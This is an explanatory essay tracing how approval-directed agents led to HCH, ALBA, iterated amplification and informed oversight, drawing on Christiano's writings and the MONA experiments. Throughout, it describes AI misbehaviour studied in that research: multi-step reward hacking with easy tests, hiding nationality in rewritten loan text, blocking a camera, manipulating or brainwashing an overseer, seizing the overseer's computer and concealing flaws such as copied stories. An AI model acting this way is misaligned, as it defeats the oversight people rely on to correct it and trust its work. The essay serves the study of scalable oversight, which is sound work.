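# How iterated amplification turned approval into supervision of decomposed reasoning

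## Approval-directed agents and the limit set by the overseer

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training AI systems to do work that people cannot reliably judge on their own. Decomposition splits a hard question into subquestions and then combines their answers. Amplification has a human overseer work with several copies of the AI system being trained, so that the group answers better than one copy alone. Distillation trains a single fast model to match the slow group's answers or to get high ratings from the group. The method alternates amplification and distillation, and each new model helps the overseer in the next round.

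The method grew out of an earlier, simpler idea, the approval-directed agent, which the computer scientist Paul Christiano published on 1 December 2014. The AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, reposted the essay in November 2018, so the copy there carries a later date. Arbital also published a copy, *Approval directed agents*. In 2014, most writers on AI safety assumed that advanced systems would pursue goals, and they asked how to make those goals acceptable to people. Christiano asked whether a capable system needed such a goal at all.

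### The rule

In Christiano's example, Hugh is the human overseer whose judgment guides the agent, Arthur. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each available action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. That is the action *a* that maximises E[R(*a*)], where R(*a*) is Hugh's considered rating and E is the average over the ratings Arthur thinks Hugh might give. A goal-directed agent instead maximises E[U(*w*)], where *w* is the state of the world that results from the action and U measures how well that state serves the goal.

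Hugh usually does not have to rate anything. Arthur predicts the rating Hugh would give, so Hugh can oversee many agents. A reader of Christiano's *Recent AI safety work* asked whether Arthur would then be an upload of Hugh, a running copy of his mind. Christiano answered that an approval-directed agent simulates its overseer no more than a goal-directed agent simulates the universe. Both make predictions, well or badly, so engineers can build a crude version of either now.

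How Arthur makes the prediction depends on the technology. If a system can answer questions in ordinary language, the programmer can ask it what score between 0 and 1 Hugh would give an action if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. The program repeats the question for every action. A system that learns only from examples is a harder case. Hugh sometimes enters a rating, Arthur updates its model of him, and at each step Arthur takes the action it predicts he would rate highest. In 2014 Christiano felt least comfortable with this version. He later added a note that it most resembled the systems he had come to think he could target. Engineers train those systems almost entirely by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small adjustments to a network's parameters to improve its score.

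### Goals, results and approval

Ought, a research organisation that worked on breaking reasoning into steps, illustrates the contrast in *The spectrum* (2022) with a company that wants an AI system to advise on product launches and hiring. The company can train the system on results by letting it make decisions, waiting for the returns, and reinforcing whatever came before high returns. This selects for decisions that look good in hindsight, and may well produce an adviser that pursues high returns as its goal. Alternatively, a manager can examine each proposal beforehand, with AI tools to help the analysis, and train the system towards proposals that look good in foresight.

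The manager still cares about profit, just as Christiano instructs Hugh to rate one action above another when he expects better consequences from it. But the decision depends on the manager's forecast rather than the adviser's. If the adviser discovers that misreporting sales raises the measured return, training on results will reinforce the misreporting, whereas a manager who understands the proposal can reject it.

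Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a version of this contrast at Google DeepMind and cite Christiano's essay as having a similar aim. Their method rewards each action with its immediate score plus an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be. Nothing that happens later in the task affects the reward for an earlier step. In one experiment, a language model first wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, where the final score also trains the first step, the model learned to write correct but trivially easy tests and then poor code that passed them. The researchers call this multi-step reward hacking, which means earning a high score through a sequence of actions the designer would not want.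 The model trained with MONA scored lower on the same kind of feedback, but its code did better on high-quality tests that the researchers had held back.

Their loan experiment shows how strictly the overseer must avoid using results. A model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each one from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of the rewritten text, while MONA training did not. But the model hid nationality again when the researchers kept the training short-sighted and replaced the overseer's forecast with the score that a frozen copy of the model got by finishing the task.

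### Claimed advantages

Christiano expected an approval-directed agent to fail gracefully. If the overseer, Hugh, is apathetic and rates actions superficially, the agent, Arthur, does careless work and someone notices. An agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the mistake, because being corrected would stop it from pursuing that goal. Arthur has no such reason unless Hugh would approve of hiding it.

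He also thought the approach locked in few design choices. A programmer who builds a goal-directed agent may fix its values, starting beliefs or theory of rational choice before anyone knows whether they are right, and the agent may never correct an error in them. Arthur can settle such questions as they arise by predicting Hugh's judgment, including how to change Arthur's own reasoning and whether to choose a better overseer. Arthur also obeys an order to shut down if Hugh would approve of Arthur doing so.

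The third advantage is that Hugh needs to know less to judge an action than to choose a goal. Choosing a goal for a very powerful system means judging whole futures, which may last billions of years and be full of things nobody now understands. In Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, which Christiano wrote about a year after the first essay, an AI system must choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Hugh can judge the choice without knowing where the diamond is, as long as he can work out which box is more likely to hold it, given the system's evidence and at least as much time to think. People can therefore actually carry out this deliberation, with help from existing AI systems, and use their ratings as training data. Hugh can easily meet this condition when the agent is weak, but it becomes very demanding when the agent knows far more than any person.

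The claim about graceful failure drew objections. In a later essay on Arbital, Christiano grouped approval-directed agents with imitators and similar systems as "act-based" agents, and argued that even a vague picture of people is enough to predict that they would not approve of an agent killing them. Christiano reported that the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that a system might wrongly generalise that people approve of whatever maximises some quantity, get that quantity slightly wrong, and predict approval for a lethal plan. Christiano thought this would be a comically bad prediction and doubted that a capable system would fail to notice. Ryan Carey, another commenter, said the reassurance holds for ordinary human actions, but that an optimiser searches for extreme ones. Carey's objection seems to me harder to answer, since Arthur's rule is to take the highest-rated action.

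### How Hugh should rate when Arthur is unsure

The obvious scale, which gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, can produce reckless behaviour. Suppose Arthur must decide whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing. Arthur believes Hugh knows for certain whether the bridge will hold. If it will, Hugh gives driving a 1, and if it won't, he gives waiting a 1. Driving then has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting 0.01, so Arthur drives. On this scale, an action's expected rating is just the probability that it is best, which doesn't account for how bad a collapse would be.

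Christiano offers two fixes and suggests using both. In the first, Hugh rates the action by what Arthur knew when it acted, so driving onto a bridge that might collapse earns a bad rating even if the bridge holds. In the second, Hugh's ratings reflect the stakes. Suppose the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and Hugh gives 1 for a safe crossing, 0 for a collapse and 0.995 for waiting. Driving has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur waits. For this to work at a 1% risk, the penalty for needless caution has to be less than a hundredth of the penalty for a collapse.

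Both repairs work better if Hugh understands what Arthur was thinking and which possibilities it had considered. Christiano later treated this as a separate problem, which he called informed oversight.

### The lesser of two abilities

Arthur, the agent, takes an action only if it looks good to Arthur and Arthur expects it to look good to Hugh, the overseer. Its decisions can therefore be no better than the judgment of the less capable of the two. For example, a good chess program should play moves that are actually strong, but if Hugh rates Arthur's moves, Arthur will play the moves Hugh thinks are strong. If Arthur can predict Hugh perfectly, it just does what Hugh would have told it to do.

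Hugh's ability here means his ability to judge with more time and help than he would have if he were acting himself, so approval can improve on imitation. He can, hypothetically, think for days about a choice Arthur makes in a second, or consult assistants and powerful computers. If he rates each of a game-playing program's decisions about which lines of play to explore, rather than its final move, the program may play better than he does. Farquhar and colleagues proved a related result: an agent trained with their method does at least as well as an expert if the overseer correctly forecasts the returns the expert would go on to earn from each position.

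But the same researchers write that the Go program AlphaGo's famous Move 37, which baffled top players when it appeared, would be difficult or impossible to reach with their method, because no human overseer would have foreseen its value. Byrnes (2026) gives a more extreme case in *Act based approval directed agents for IDA skeptics*, in which an AI system inventing new nanotechnology may consider plans in terms its supervisor has never encountered, so a learned imitation of that supervisor has no basis for rating them. Byrnes doubts that iterated amplification will solve this problem, but thinks the approval idea is worth keeping without it.

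The experiments on weaker overseers are small. Farquhar and colleagues added random error to a perfect overseer's forecasts in a grid world where an agent could block a camera and collect its reward twice. The agent did the intended task less consistently, and with more error it had to plan further ahead to do well. Planning further ahead also made it more likely to block the camera, but even with large errors the researchers could find a planning length at which it performed well without reward hacking.

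Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the perfect overseer with a learned one. In the reference results, ordinary training led to reward hacking in 91.5% of cases, while training with the perfect overseer led to none and produced the intended behaviour in 99.9%. With Heath's best learned overseer, the agent also never hacked the reward, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. That agent trained for 1,536 steps, against roughly a million in the original work. Most of the shortfall may therefore come from short training, so the result is weak evidence of how much an imperfect overseer reduces intended behaviour.

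The limit affects safety as well as performance, because Hugh can overrate Arthur's actions. An agent that searches widely for highly rated actions may find ones that Hugh rates highly because he does not understand them. Christiano conceded in *Abstract approval-direction* that with human raters the search could find actions that distort a person's judgment as soon as the person sees them, and that some researchers considered this fatal to the approach.

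Byrnes, following a 2018 discussion by the researcher Abram Demski, explains that an agent that maximises the rating Hugh will give later has a reason to brainwash him. Having the agent submit its plans to Hugh as he is now removes that reason, because he would reject a plan to brainwash him. This works only if Hugh can recognise such a plan. MONA has the same gap. It removes the incentive to set up a deception over several steps, but the agent can still gain by misleading the overseer within a single step.

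### Approving the internal steps

Christiano first responded to the problem of wrong ratings by applying approval to the agent's internal decisions. To predict Hugh's ratings, Arthur has to make many such decisions, such as which calculation to run next. If Arthur makes them in pursuit of a high rating, it has a goal after all. Christiano suggested that Arthur could instead take each internal step because Hugh would approve of that step. Such an agent would not search for errors in Hugh's ratings, because Hugh would not approve of its doing so.

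Approval cannot direct every internal step, because checking whether Hugh would approve of a step itself requires the machine to move data, and asking for approval of each movement would never end. Christiano replied that the lowest levels can follow fixed instructions or simple habits, which the designer chose because they tend to produce approved behaviour. Hugh can also misjudge an internal step as easily as an external action, so approval of the parts helps only where he judges them better than the whole.

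The approach also assumes that the designer has some control over the agent's parts. In the 2014 essay, Christiano considered the alternative, a black-box search that tries out many agents and keeps those that behave well, and thought it probably could not produce approval-directed agents. Data on approval would be scarce, and the search would favour agents that internally aimed at whatever measure it used. Agents that won high approval in tests might not seek it elsewhere, much as evolution selected humans for reproduction without making them reliably maximise their number of offspring. He thought AI was unlikely to be developed this way anyway.

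Christiano later withdrew the section's conclusions in a note that appears in the reposted essay and seems to date from 2016 or earlier. He now felt that powerful black-box search or gradient descent could probably produce approval-directed agents, and he made it his main priority either to handle that case or to find out exactly what stood in the way. The note does not answer the three problems.

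If gradient descent shapes the agent's internals, Hugh mostly has to judge the agent by its outputs, and his judgment has to be good enough to catch what a capable agent might find. In the Arbital essay, Christiano had already listed one way to improve Hugh's judgment, letting Arthur advise him on the ratings. He later wrote on Arbital that act-based agents "only have as much foresight as the user", and that users would need to be roughly the intellectual peers of their AI systems. He thought a user who took a few days to evaluate a decision the system made in seconds would be close enough, and that people could use other AI systems of the same kind to keep up.

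## From one overseer to a judgment built from subquestions

On 21 December 2014, twenty days after his first essay, Christiano proposed that Hugh, the human overseer, should get help from Arthur, the agent he was judging. Over the next four years, Christiano developed this into a training method in which the overseer gets help in the form of answers to separate subquestions.

### Letting Hugh consult Arthur

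Christiano called the idea bootstrapping. It assumes that a weak agent, given a long time to think, can oversee a slightly smarter agent, which can then oversee one slightly smarter still. Christiano expected the process to continue until the available technology, rather than the overseer, limited the agents' intelligence.

This takes only a small change to the original rule. Arthur still predicts how Hugh would rate each action, but the rating is now what Hugh would say if someone asked him about the action instead of carrying it out. Before answering, Hugh can consult Arthur. Suppose Arthur proposes signing a contract with a supplier, and Hugh asks Arthur whether that supplier has missed deadlines before. Arthur's reply is also an action, so Arthur gives the reply it expects Hugh to rate highest, and Hugh could consult Arthur about that rating too. The same rule covers every level of consultation,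 so the programmer never has to write out the chain of questions.

Hugh doesn't have to work through the chain either. As before, he can rate a sample of Arthur's actions. At first Arthur has little data and isn't much help. Arthur's help improves as the ratings accumulate, so Hugh's later ratings come from a more capable pair than his early ones.

Christiano had not yet specified what Hugh should ask, or how he would notice that Arthur's help was wrong.

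### Reviewing a sample of actions

In *Concrete approval-directed agents*, Christiano turned the idea into a procedure that he said programmers could already code. One learning algorithm, A, proposes actions, and another, B, can challenge them.

1. A proposes an action. In 99% of cases the system simply carries it out.
2. In the other 1%, B either accepts the proposal or challenges it. If B accepts, the system carries out the action and B receives a payoff of 0.
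3. If B challenges, the overseer examines the proposal with the help of other agents. She gives A a payoff of 1 for a good proposal and −1 for a bad one. B receives 1 if the challenge was appropriate and −1 if it was not.
4. The system drops the challenged proposal and asks A for a new one.

If B assigns probability *p* to a challenge being appropriate, its expected reward for challenging is *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1. Accepting earns 0, so challenging is better only when *p* is above one half, and B learns to challenge proposals it estimates are more likely bad than good. A learns only from cases the overseer scores, so it acts as if every action will be scored, and even rare reviews can shape all of its actions.

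The overseer's helpers are agents of the same kind. They look for possible faults in A's proposal and work out how serious those faults are. They follow the same four steps, except that B sees all of their proposals instead of 1% of them. A challenge to a helper leads to another review, so challenges have to be fairly rare. Suppose each review involves 20 proposals from helpers and B challenges one in 50 of them. Each review then leads to 0.4 more on average, so one original challenge leads to about 1.7 reviews in total. If B challenged one in ten, each review would lead to two more on average, and the overseer would never finish.

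Christiano set a demanding standard for success. If engineers could train an AI system to design a rocket as a way to make more paperclips, they should also be able to train an approval-directed agent to design one, without needing many more resources and without side effects that the overseer would dislike.

To reach this standard, an AI system must explain its choices almost as well as it makes them, which Christiano called a tall order. For example, training a drone on how well it flies is much easier than having it explain to a person why a particular motor command was right. The overseer and her helpers must also learn to evaluate such explanations without any outside score to check their judgments against.

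A must also be unable to earn approval by undermining the review. If A lies, B or another helper can rebut the lie. But they can't respond in time if A's proposal threatens the overseer, or takes over her computer and registers her approval before she consults anyone. In an earlier version of the procedure, a slightly less intelligent algorithm, C, filtered everything that A and B told the overseer. Christiano removed C after realising that A and B might implicitly communicate with it, and wrote that this might be a bad omen of surprises to come. As far as he knew, nobody had yet studied how people could work with one version of a learning system to understand the next.

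### Humans consulting copies of themselves

On 29 January 2016, Christiano described an idealised form of this kind of help and named it HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH", a recursive acronym Yudkowsky had suggested.

Hugh has a machine that answers questions. Its answer to any question is the answer Hugh would give if he had the machine. Hugh is therefore consulting a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, without end. Each copy is only as able as Hugh, but if every copy asks ten questions and the chain stops six levels below Hugh, more than 1.1 million copies contribute to a single answer.

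Nobody can build HCH, and Christiano meant it as a definition. The 2014 essay left open what Hugh's long consideration would involve. HCH specifies this exactly by replacing one Hugh who thinks for years with many Hughs who consult one another. Christiano thought HCH had plenty of problems, but he knew of no better way to define a person's enlightened judgment precisely.

He also defined versions that engineers could build. One replaces the perfect machine with an algorithm that predicts what a human would answer after consulting the same algorithm. This is easier to build because the algorithm only has to predict one person with an assistant, rather than the whole endless tree. However, it will generally be worse at predicting what HCH would answer.

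Another version, max-HCH, keeps the approval rule. Given a question *q*, a learning algorithm searches for the answer *x* that maximises E[R(*x*, *q*)], where R is the rating from a human who can consult max-HCH before rating the answer. This answer can differ a great deal from that of the prediction version, which gives what an assisted human would write, when people recognise good answers that they could not have produced.

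Neither version can be more capable than the algorithm inside it. Christiano's intuition was that max-HCH could probably match its algorithm's ability but the prediction version probably could not. He was unsure whether such systems would follow the human's judgment. A more guarded human gets less capability out of the system but is more likely to keep it serving human interests. Christiano did not know whether a prudent person could have both.

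### ALBA

HCH does not include a training schedule. Christiano supplied one in February 2016 with ALBA, short for "algorithm learning by bootstrapped approval-maximization". It alternates between fast agents, A₁, A₂ and so on, and slow overseers, B₀, B₁ and so on. (These letters have nothing to do with the proposer A and challenger B of the earlier procedure.)

- B₀ is a human.
- Aₙ is an agent that learns by reinforcement. When it takes action *a* in state *s*, and *t* is the record of the computation that led to the action, its reward is Bₙ₋₁(*s*, *a*, *t*).
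- Bₙ is Aₙ run many times as the controller of a step-by-step workspace. The workspace starts from the question of how good the action is, and the work ends with a rating.

The human trains A₁, many runs of A₁ together make up B₁, B₁ trains A₂, and the cycle repeats. The record *t* is included because of the informed oversight problem.

A commenter on a later critique, also titled *ALBA*, explained that A₁ is faster than the human who trains it but not better, so the gain in quality has to come from the slow step, in which the agent does far more thinking than it could in one run. Nobody has a definition of "better" that would confirm the gain, so researchers can only look at the procedure and judge that it ought to help. The commenter also pointed out that each agent maximises only its next reward, not the sum of its future rewards. Any long-term planning therefore has to come through the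 overseer's rating, as in the MONA experiments.

Christiano later described a workspace of this kind in detail under the name meta-execution. It consists of messages, which are pieces of text that can contain pointers to other messages or to copies of the agent. A copy sees only a few messages at a time. It can follow a pointer to another message, start a new copy, ask a copy a question and read the reply, or finish by writing its own answer. This lets the agent work on something much too large for any one copy to read. To sort a long list, for instance, one copy can send a pointer to the list and get back a pointer to the sorted version, without seeing most of the entries.

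The first copy starts with a budget of perhaps a billion operations, which keeps the work finite. It uses one operation each time it looks at or sends a message, and when it asks a question, it must pass on part of its budget for answering it. A copy that runs out must reply immediately, even if only to report that it needs more. To turn the final message into a number, the program asks simple questions, such as whether the number is zero and whether it is even or odd.

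In ALBA as Christiano defined it, the human rates only the first agent. In *Scalable AI control*, Christiano (2017) gave the human a part in every round. An expert trains a weak agent, the two then work together for longer to find better decisions, and the pair trains the next agent. One of the unsolved problems he listed was how to ensure that the human and the agent, given the extra time, outperform the agent alone while remaining aligned, meaning still trying to do what the human wants.

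In March 2017 Christiano suggested giving the human an hour per decision and letting them consult the agent thousands of times. Each rating would then take so many resources that the total needed for training would depend heavily on how often the agent needed one. He would be happy if learning the reward and making the agent reliable added 10% to that total. He would also be happy if the system called on the overseer once every 10,000 runs of the agent and each call used as many resources as 1,000 runs, which adds another 10%. He also considered training a series of agents, each taking only a fifth as long to train as its successor. The whole series would take 25% longer to train than the last agent alone.

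An option that takes fewer resources is to keep a single agent that helps the human set the agent's rewards. Christiano thought this was more practical but also riskier. If the human always relies on the current agent, the agent may manipulate the reward, and the manipulated reward may encourage more manipulation. To break the loop, the human can give some ratings without the agent's help, or the system can sometimes use an older version of the agent.

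### Asking copies of the assistant

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, October 2018) presented a simpler formulation called iterated amplification. A human expert, H, is combined with several copies of X, the assistant in training, to form a system called Amplify^H(X). X learns from this combined system instead of from H alone.

When the combined system receives a question Q, H thinks of a subquestion Q₁ that would help, and a copy of X gives an answer A₁. H then asks Q₂, which can depend on A₁. After a fixed number of subquestions, *k*, H writes an answer A to the original question. X then trains on pairs of questions and final answers until it can predict the combined system's answer from Q alone.

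At the start, X answers at random, so H gets nothing useful from it. H can still answer some questions unaided, and X learns to copy those answers. H can then break slightly harder questions into pieces that X can handle, and X learns to copy the resulting answers too. The combined system of H and X always stays a little more capable than X alone, so the target X is trained to match keeps moving as X improves.

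Christiano and colleagues point out that the group does not have to be efficient, since X can still learn from ten copies that together do only 10% better than one. They compare the group to a human organisation, but expect it to be easier to coordinate. Copies of X can work one after another when a task is hard to do in parallel, and they have no careers or conflicting preferences that need managing.

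H remains necessary because the method has no outside measure of success. A program that learns Go can play against itself and check who won, but no such check exists for an economic policy. H implicitly defines a good answer by choosing which subquestions to ask and how to combine their answers. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification*, describes the human as demonstrating how to break a task down instead of providing labelled data or a reward function. OpenAI also said the idea was at a very early stage, since the researchers had tested it only on toy algorithmic tasks.

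### Comparing two transit designs

One of the paper's examples is a choice between two designs for a public transit system. A developer could train an AI system to copy human judgments of such designs, but those judgments may be far from the best possible. The developer could instead train it to predict how transit systems turn out, but would have to wait ten years for each new result. With amplification, H splits the comparison into questions like these, which shorten the paper's own outline:

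- Which design is more useful?
  - Which routes and groups of passengers does each serve well or badly?
  - How many people can each design carry, and how many are likely to use it?
  - How fast is each, and how often will it break down or run late?
- Which design costs more in total?
  - What would construction cost, judging by comparable projects?
  - What would maintenance cost over the years?
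  - What harm would the project do in other ways, such as disruption during the work or changes to the landscape?
  - How should costs now weigh against costs later?
    - What interest would the city pay on its debt?
    - What could the same money earn elsewhere?
    - How much do we prefer to pay later, for its own sake?
- What could go wrong with each design?

In a single training step, H asks only the three main questions, and three copies of X answer them directly. The copy that compares costs does not ask about construction or maintenance. It can still answer well because "Which design costs more in total?" was the training question at other times, and H then split it into the parts listed beneath it. The lower questions went through the same process, so the full tree is spread across the whole of training.

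For this to work, X has to train on all the subquestions as well as the questions people care about. The designer must choose a broad enough set of training questions, since a copy of X that was never trained to estimate maintenance costs will do it poorly when H needs that estimate.

Nobody has to read everything either. The two proposals might be hundreds of pages long, but the question about maintenance depends on only some of those pages, and a smaller question might depend on a single fact. H can look up small parts of the documents when necessary and otherwise rely on X's answers.

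Suppose one design uses rail and the other uses buses. The copies of X estimate that rail would cost $2 billion to build and $50 million a year to maintain, and that buses would cost $1.6 billion to build and $80 million a year to maintain. H combines these answers to compare the total costs over 30 years, and which design is cheaper depends on how much H discounts future costs. At a discount rate of 2% a year, which makes a cost count about 2% less for each year of delay, rail comes to about $3.1 billion and buses to $3.4 billion. At 8% a year, rail comes to about $2.56 billion and buses to about $2.50 billion.

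Copies of X can estimate the interest rate and the return on other investments, since those are matters of fact. How much people today should care about a bill due in 25 years is partly a value judgment, which at first only H can make. Elsewhere in the tree, if rail carries more commuters but buses reach more of the poorer districts, H has to decide how much each benefit counts. H also has to decide how much risk of a serious construction failure the city should accept.

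Suppose H uses the lower discount rate, cares most about the number of commuters, finds the risks acceptable and answers that rail is better. X trains on that answer. Over many such questions, X learns to estimate costs and benefits and to weigh them as H does, even if H weighs them badly. Eventually X can help H with the weighing too.

After training, X can answer the original question in one step. Christiano and colleagues write that the procedure X learns will generally not mirror the tree, and that X may learn to treat the problem as a whole. They count this as an advantage, because solving the pieces separately can be much less efficient. But it means that H supervised the reasoning that produced the training answers, not the reasoning X uses to reproduce them.

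### Turning the verdict into approval

So far X has only learned to predict the group's verdict, and nobody has rated its actions. The same tree can also produce approval. If X's task is to design a transit system, H and the copies of X can consider how good its proposal is, or whether it is better than another, and their conclusion can serve as X's reward. Christiano and colleagues did not test this in 2018, but they suspected that many important applications would need it.

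William_S (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework*, described how the training would work. The current model samples an answer *x* to a question *q*. An amplified version of the model then scores how good *x* is as an answer to *q*. If *p*(*x*) is the probability that the model gives that answer, training adjusts the model's parameters in the direction

score(*x*, *q*) × ∇ log *p*(*x*),

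where ∇ log *p*(*x*) is the direction that makes *x* more likely. Over many samples, highly rated answers become more common and poorly rated ones rarer. With unlimited computation and perfect training, the model would always give the answer that the amplified overseer rates highest. That is the approval-directed agent's rule again, with a group in place of Hugh.

In the comments, Christiano explained that he usually had reinforcement learning in mind for distillation, the step in which a fast model learns from the slow group. The model still writes its answer one word at a time, but another commenter, Rohin Shah, pointed out that every word before the last can receive no reward, with the overseer scoring the answer once it is complete.

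William_S was at first puzzled about how getting better at choosing actions could make the system better at judging them. In an Atari game, for example, a model that learns to pick good moves has not obviously learned to rate them. His solution was that judging a move involves other questions, and the overseer can also rate the answers to some of these. One such question might be what information about the move's consequences would be most useful for rating it. The system can train the model on how useful that information turns out to be, and better information then leads to better ratings of moves.

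He thought that whether copying or rewards worked better would depend on the task. Copying can be faster when the human examples are good, since the model doesn't have to find good answers by trial and error. Copying is also less likely to produce surprises. Rewards can work better when the examples are poor or hard to reproduce. Wei Dai, another commenter, asked whether long training on rewards would eventually turn up answers that exploited some flaw in the amplified overseer, and so teach the model to give them. William_S agreed that it could, and thought copying had the same problem if the humans being copied searched widely for the highest-scoring answer. One hope he mentioned was that the overseer could spend more computation on each answer as the search went on, but nobody had yet shown that this would work.

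### What amplification added to approval

The 2014 essay already allowed Hugh to consult assistants, but the judgment was his. In the 2018 method, a group makes the judgment together: H chooses the subquestions and combines the answers, while copies of X do most of the work in between. To save H's time, Christiano and colleagues train a second model to predict H's subquestions and final answers, and this model stands in for H in most of the training. They expect it to need much less data than a model learning the whole task, because it learns only to split questions and combine answers. A capable agent may need far more judgments than people could give. *Act based approval directed agents for IDA skeptics* points out that one person going about an ordinary day considers several plans a second, or millions a year.

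The group can also judge material that no member has seen in full. H sees some of the documents and the answers from the copies of X, each of which handles a narrower question. This makes large problems manageable, but H usually doesn't see how a copy reached its answer. ALBA gave the overseer a record of the agent's computation so that the overseer could check this. The 2018 method has no such record, so H has to notice a bad answer by examining its content or asking another copy.

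The largest change is in how the overseer improves. Hugh could take more time or find better advisers, but the original rule did nothing to make him more capable as Arthur improved. With amplification, every improvement in X gives H better helpers, and H's better answers then train the next version of X. The improvement continues only as long as H and several copies of X can outperform one copy. Mistakes also carry forward, because X learns the wrong answers that H accepts in one round, and H relies on that version of X in the next.

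## Arguments that each round of training keeps the system aligned

Christiano hoped that good intentions would carry forward from one round of training to the next, just as mistakes do. He sketched a proof that every agent in ALBA's alternating series of agents and overseers would be aligned, but pointed out that the proof had a gap.

### The two lemmas

The proof uses induction, which shows that a claim holds for the first member of a series and that, if it holds for one member, it holds for the next. The series begins with B₀, a human, who counts as aligned by definition. Two lemmas, or intermediate claims, cover the later steps.

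- The bootstrapping lemma: if the agent Aₙ is aligned, then Bₙ, which consists of many copies of Aₙ working together for longer, is also aligned, and is more able than Aₙ.
- The oversight lemma: if the overseer Bₙ₋₁ is aligned and more able than the agent Aₙ, then training Aₙ to win the overseer's approval makes Aₙ aligned.

The human trains A₁, so the oversight lemma implies that A₁ is aligned. Copies of A₁ make up B₁, so the bootstrapping lemma implies that B₁ is aligned. B₁ then trains A₂, and the argument repeats for as many rounds as the developers run.

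Ability has to grow from round to round. Each agent is weaker than the overseer that trained it, so its copies must gain more ability by working together than was lost in training. Suppose the human scores 100 for ability, training loses 10 points and teamwork gains 20. A₁ then scores 90, B₁ 110, A₂ 100 and B₂ 120. If teamwork gained only 8 points, B₁ would score 98 and scores would keep falling with each round.

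The bootstrapping lemma rests mainly on an intuition about people. Christiano expected that if many copies of himself worked on a problem together, each would make an honest effort to help the group and correct its mistakes. But helpful members can still form an unhelpful group. One copy might ask what the user wants and receive a description of the user's values, and another might then ask which behaviour is best according to that description. Both questions look harmless, but together they create an agent that pursues a fixed goal, which may be slightly wrong. Approval was supposed to avoid this. Christiano concluded that the human must not only be sensible but also understand which kinds of optimisation cause trouble. He considered this an important unsolved problem.

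Yudkowsky raised a more general objection, based on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese messages by following written rules. Even if the room as a whole understands Chinese, the person inside can't use that understanding to order the food they like. Similarly, a large group of copies might understand things that no single copy does, and the copies' good intentions might have no influence on how that understanding is used. Christiano replied that misalignment comes from particular kinds of optimisation, and that he wanted to start with weak agents that do none of it and combine them without adding any. He was not arguing that a system is aligned whenever its parts are. Designers can look for these kinds of optimisation, but his reply doesn't prove the lemma.

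### Where the oversight lemma breaks

The argument for the oversight lemma has four steps.

1. The agent takes the action that it expects the overseer to rate highest.
2. The overseer is aligned, so it tries to rate each action by how well the action serves the human.
3. The overseer is more able than the agent, so the agent cannot expect to find errors in the ratings.
4. The agent's best way to earn a high rating is therefore to take the action it thinks will serve the human best, which is what an aligned agent would do.

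According to Christiano, the failure is in the third step. An overseer can be more capable than the agent overall and still miss a flaw that the agent noticed while choosing an action. The agent may then pick exactly the actions whose flaws it noticed and the overseer missed.

An overseer's high average accuracy does not prevent an agent from choosing overrated actions. Suppose the agent considers 1,000 actions, and the overseer would rate 990 of them correctly and overrate the other ten. An agent that chose at random would pick an overrated action 1% of the time. But if those ten have the highest ratings, an agent that can predict the ratings will pick one of them every time.

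The wiki entry by jessicat, in *Informed oversight*, expresses the condition for step three in symbols. Let U(*y*) be the true value of an action *y*, and let B(*y*) be the reward the overseer gives it. The agent maximises E[B(*y*)], where E is the average over what the agent thinks possible. This is equal to

E[U(*y*)] + E[B(*y*) − U(*y*)].

If the agent expects the second term, the overseer's error, to be zero for every action, maximising the reward is the same as maximising the true value. The entry's term for such a rating is an "efficient estimate" relative to the agent. If the agent can predict that the overseer will overrate some actions, the error leads it to favour those actions. As jessicat notes, oversight can be difficult even when the overseer is smarter than the agent.

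Suppose an agent is asked to write original stories but copies one from an obscure magazine. The overseer is a better writer and critic than the agent but has never seen the magazine. The overseer might have to search everything ever published to rule out copying, whereas the agent only had to find one good story to copy.

### Making the agent show its work

Christiano's proposed remedy was to ensure that the overseer knows whatever the agent knew when it chose the action. How to do this is the informed oversight problem. Taylor (2016) listed it among eight open research topics and described the goal as training a system to take actions that help an intelligent overseer assess its performance accurately.

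A commenter asked Christiano why the overseer couldn't give a low rating to any action it didn't understand. The agent would then be no better than its overseer, the commenter argued, but later rounds of amplification could make up the difference. Christiano answered that this would make the method uncompetitive. If a model trained on historical data can predict that an action will turn out well and the overseer can't, the overseer's ratings won't train the agent to take that action, and developers who train on results will get a more useful system.

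An overseer needs to do more than watch everything the agent does. One responsible for computer security could see every bit that crosses an interface and still have almost no idea whether the bits were harmful. The overseer has to know the facts that the agent knows, which is a smaller task than understanding everything about how the agent works.

One way to learn those facts is to have the agent explain its actions. The agent produces an action and an explanation, and its reward is the overseer's rating of the action plus a bonus for how informative the explanation is. Saunders points out a weakness of this scheme in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, since a good explanation sometimes lowers the action's rating.

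Suppose the story-writing agent would get 0.9 for a copied story if it hid the copying, and 0.2 if it admitted it. An original story would get 0.5. With a bonus of 0.3 for a full explanation, admitting the copying gets 0.5 and an original story gets 0.8, but hiding the copying still gets 0.9. Raising the bonus to 0.5 would bring the original story to 1.0 and solve the problem in this case. But the designer would need to know in advance how much reward an agent could gain by hiding a flaw. The overseer would also have to deny the bonus to an explanation that leaves out the copying, which it could do reliably only if it could detect the copying.

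Reviewing a sample of actions, as in Christiano's earlier procedure, can also encourage honesty if the overseer questions the agent at length, as a tax inspector might go through a company's expenses. Lies tend to produce accounts that don't add up. If concealing a flaw gains the agent *g*, such an audit happens with probability *q*, the audit exposes the flaw with probability *d*, and exposure costs the agent *P*, then honesty pays when

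*q* × *d* × *P* > *g*.

A heavy penalty can therefore make up for rare audits. With *g* = 0.5, *q* = 1% and *d* = 50%, the penalty must exceed 100. If *d* is zero, no penalty is large enough, because the overseer cannot find what the agent has hidden, however long it looks.

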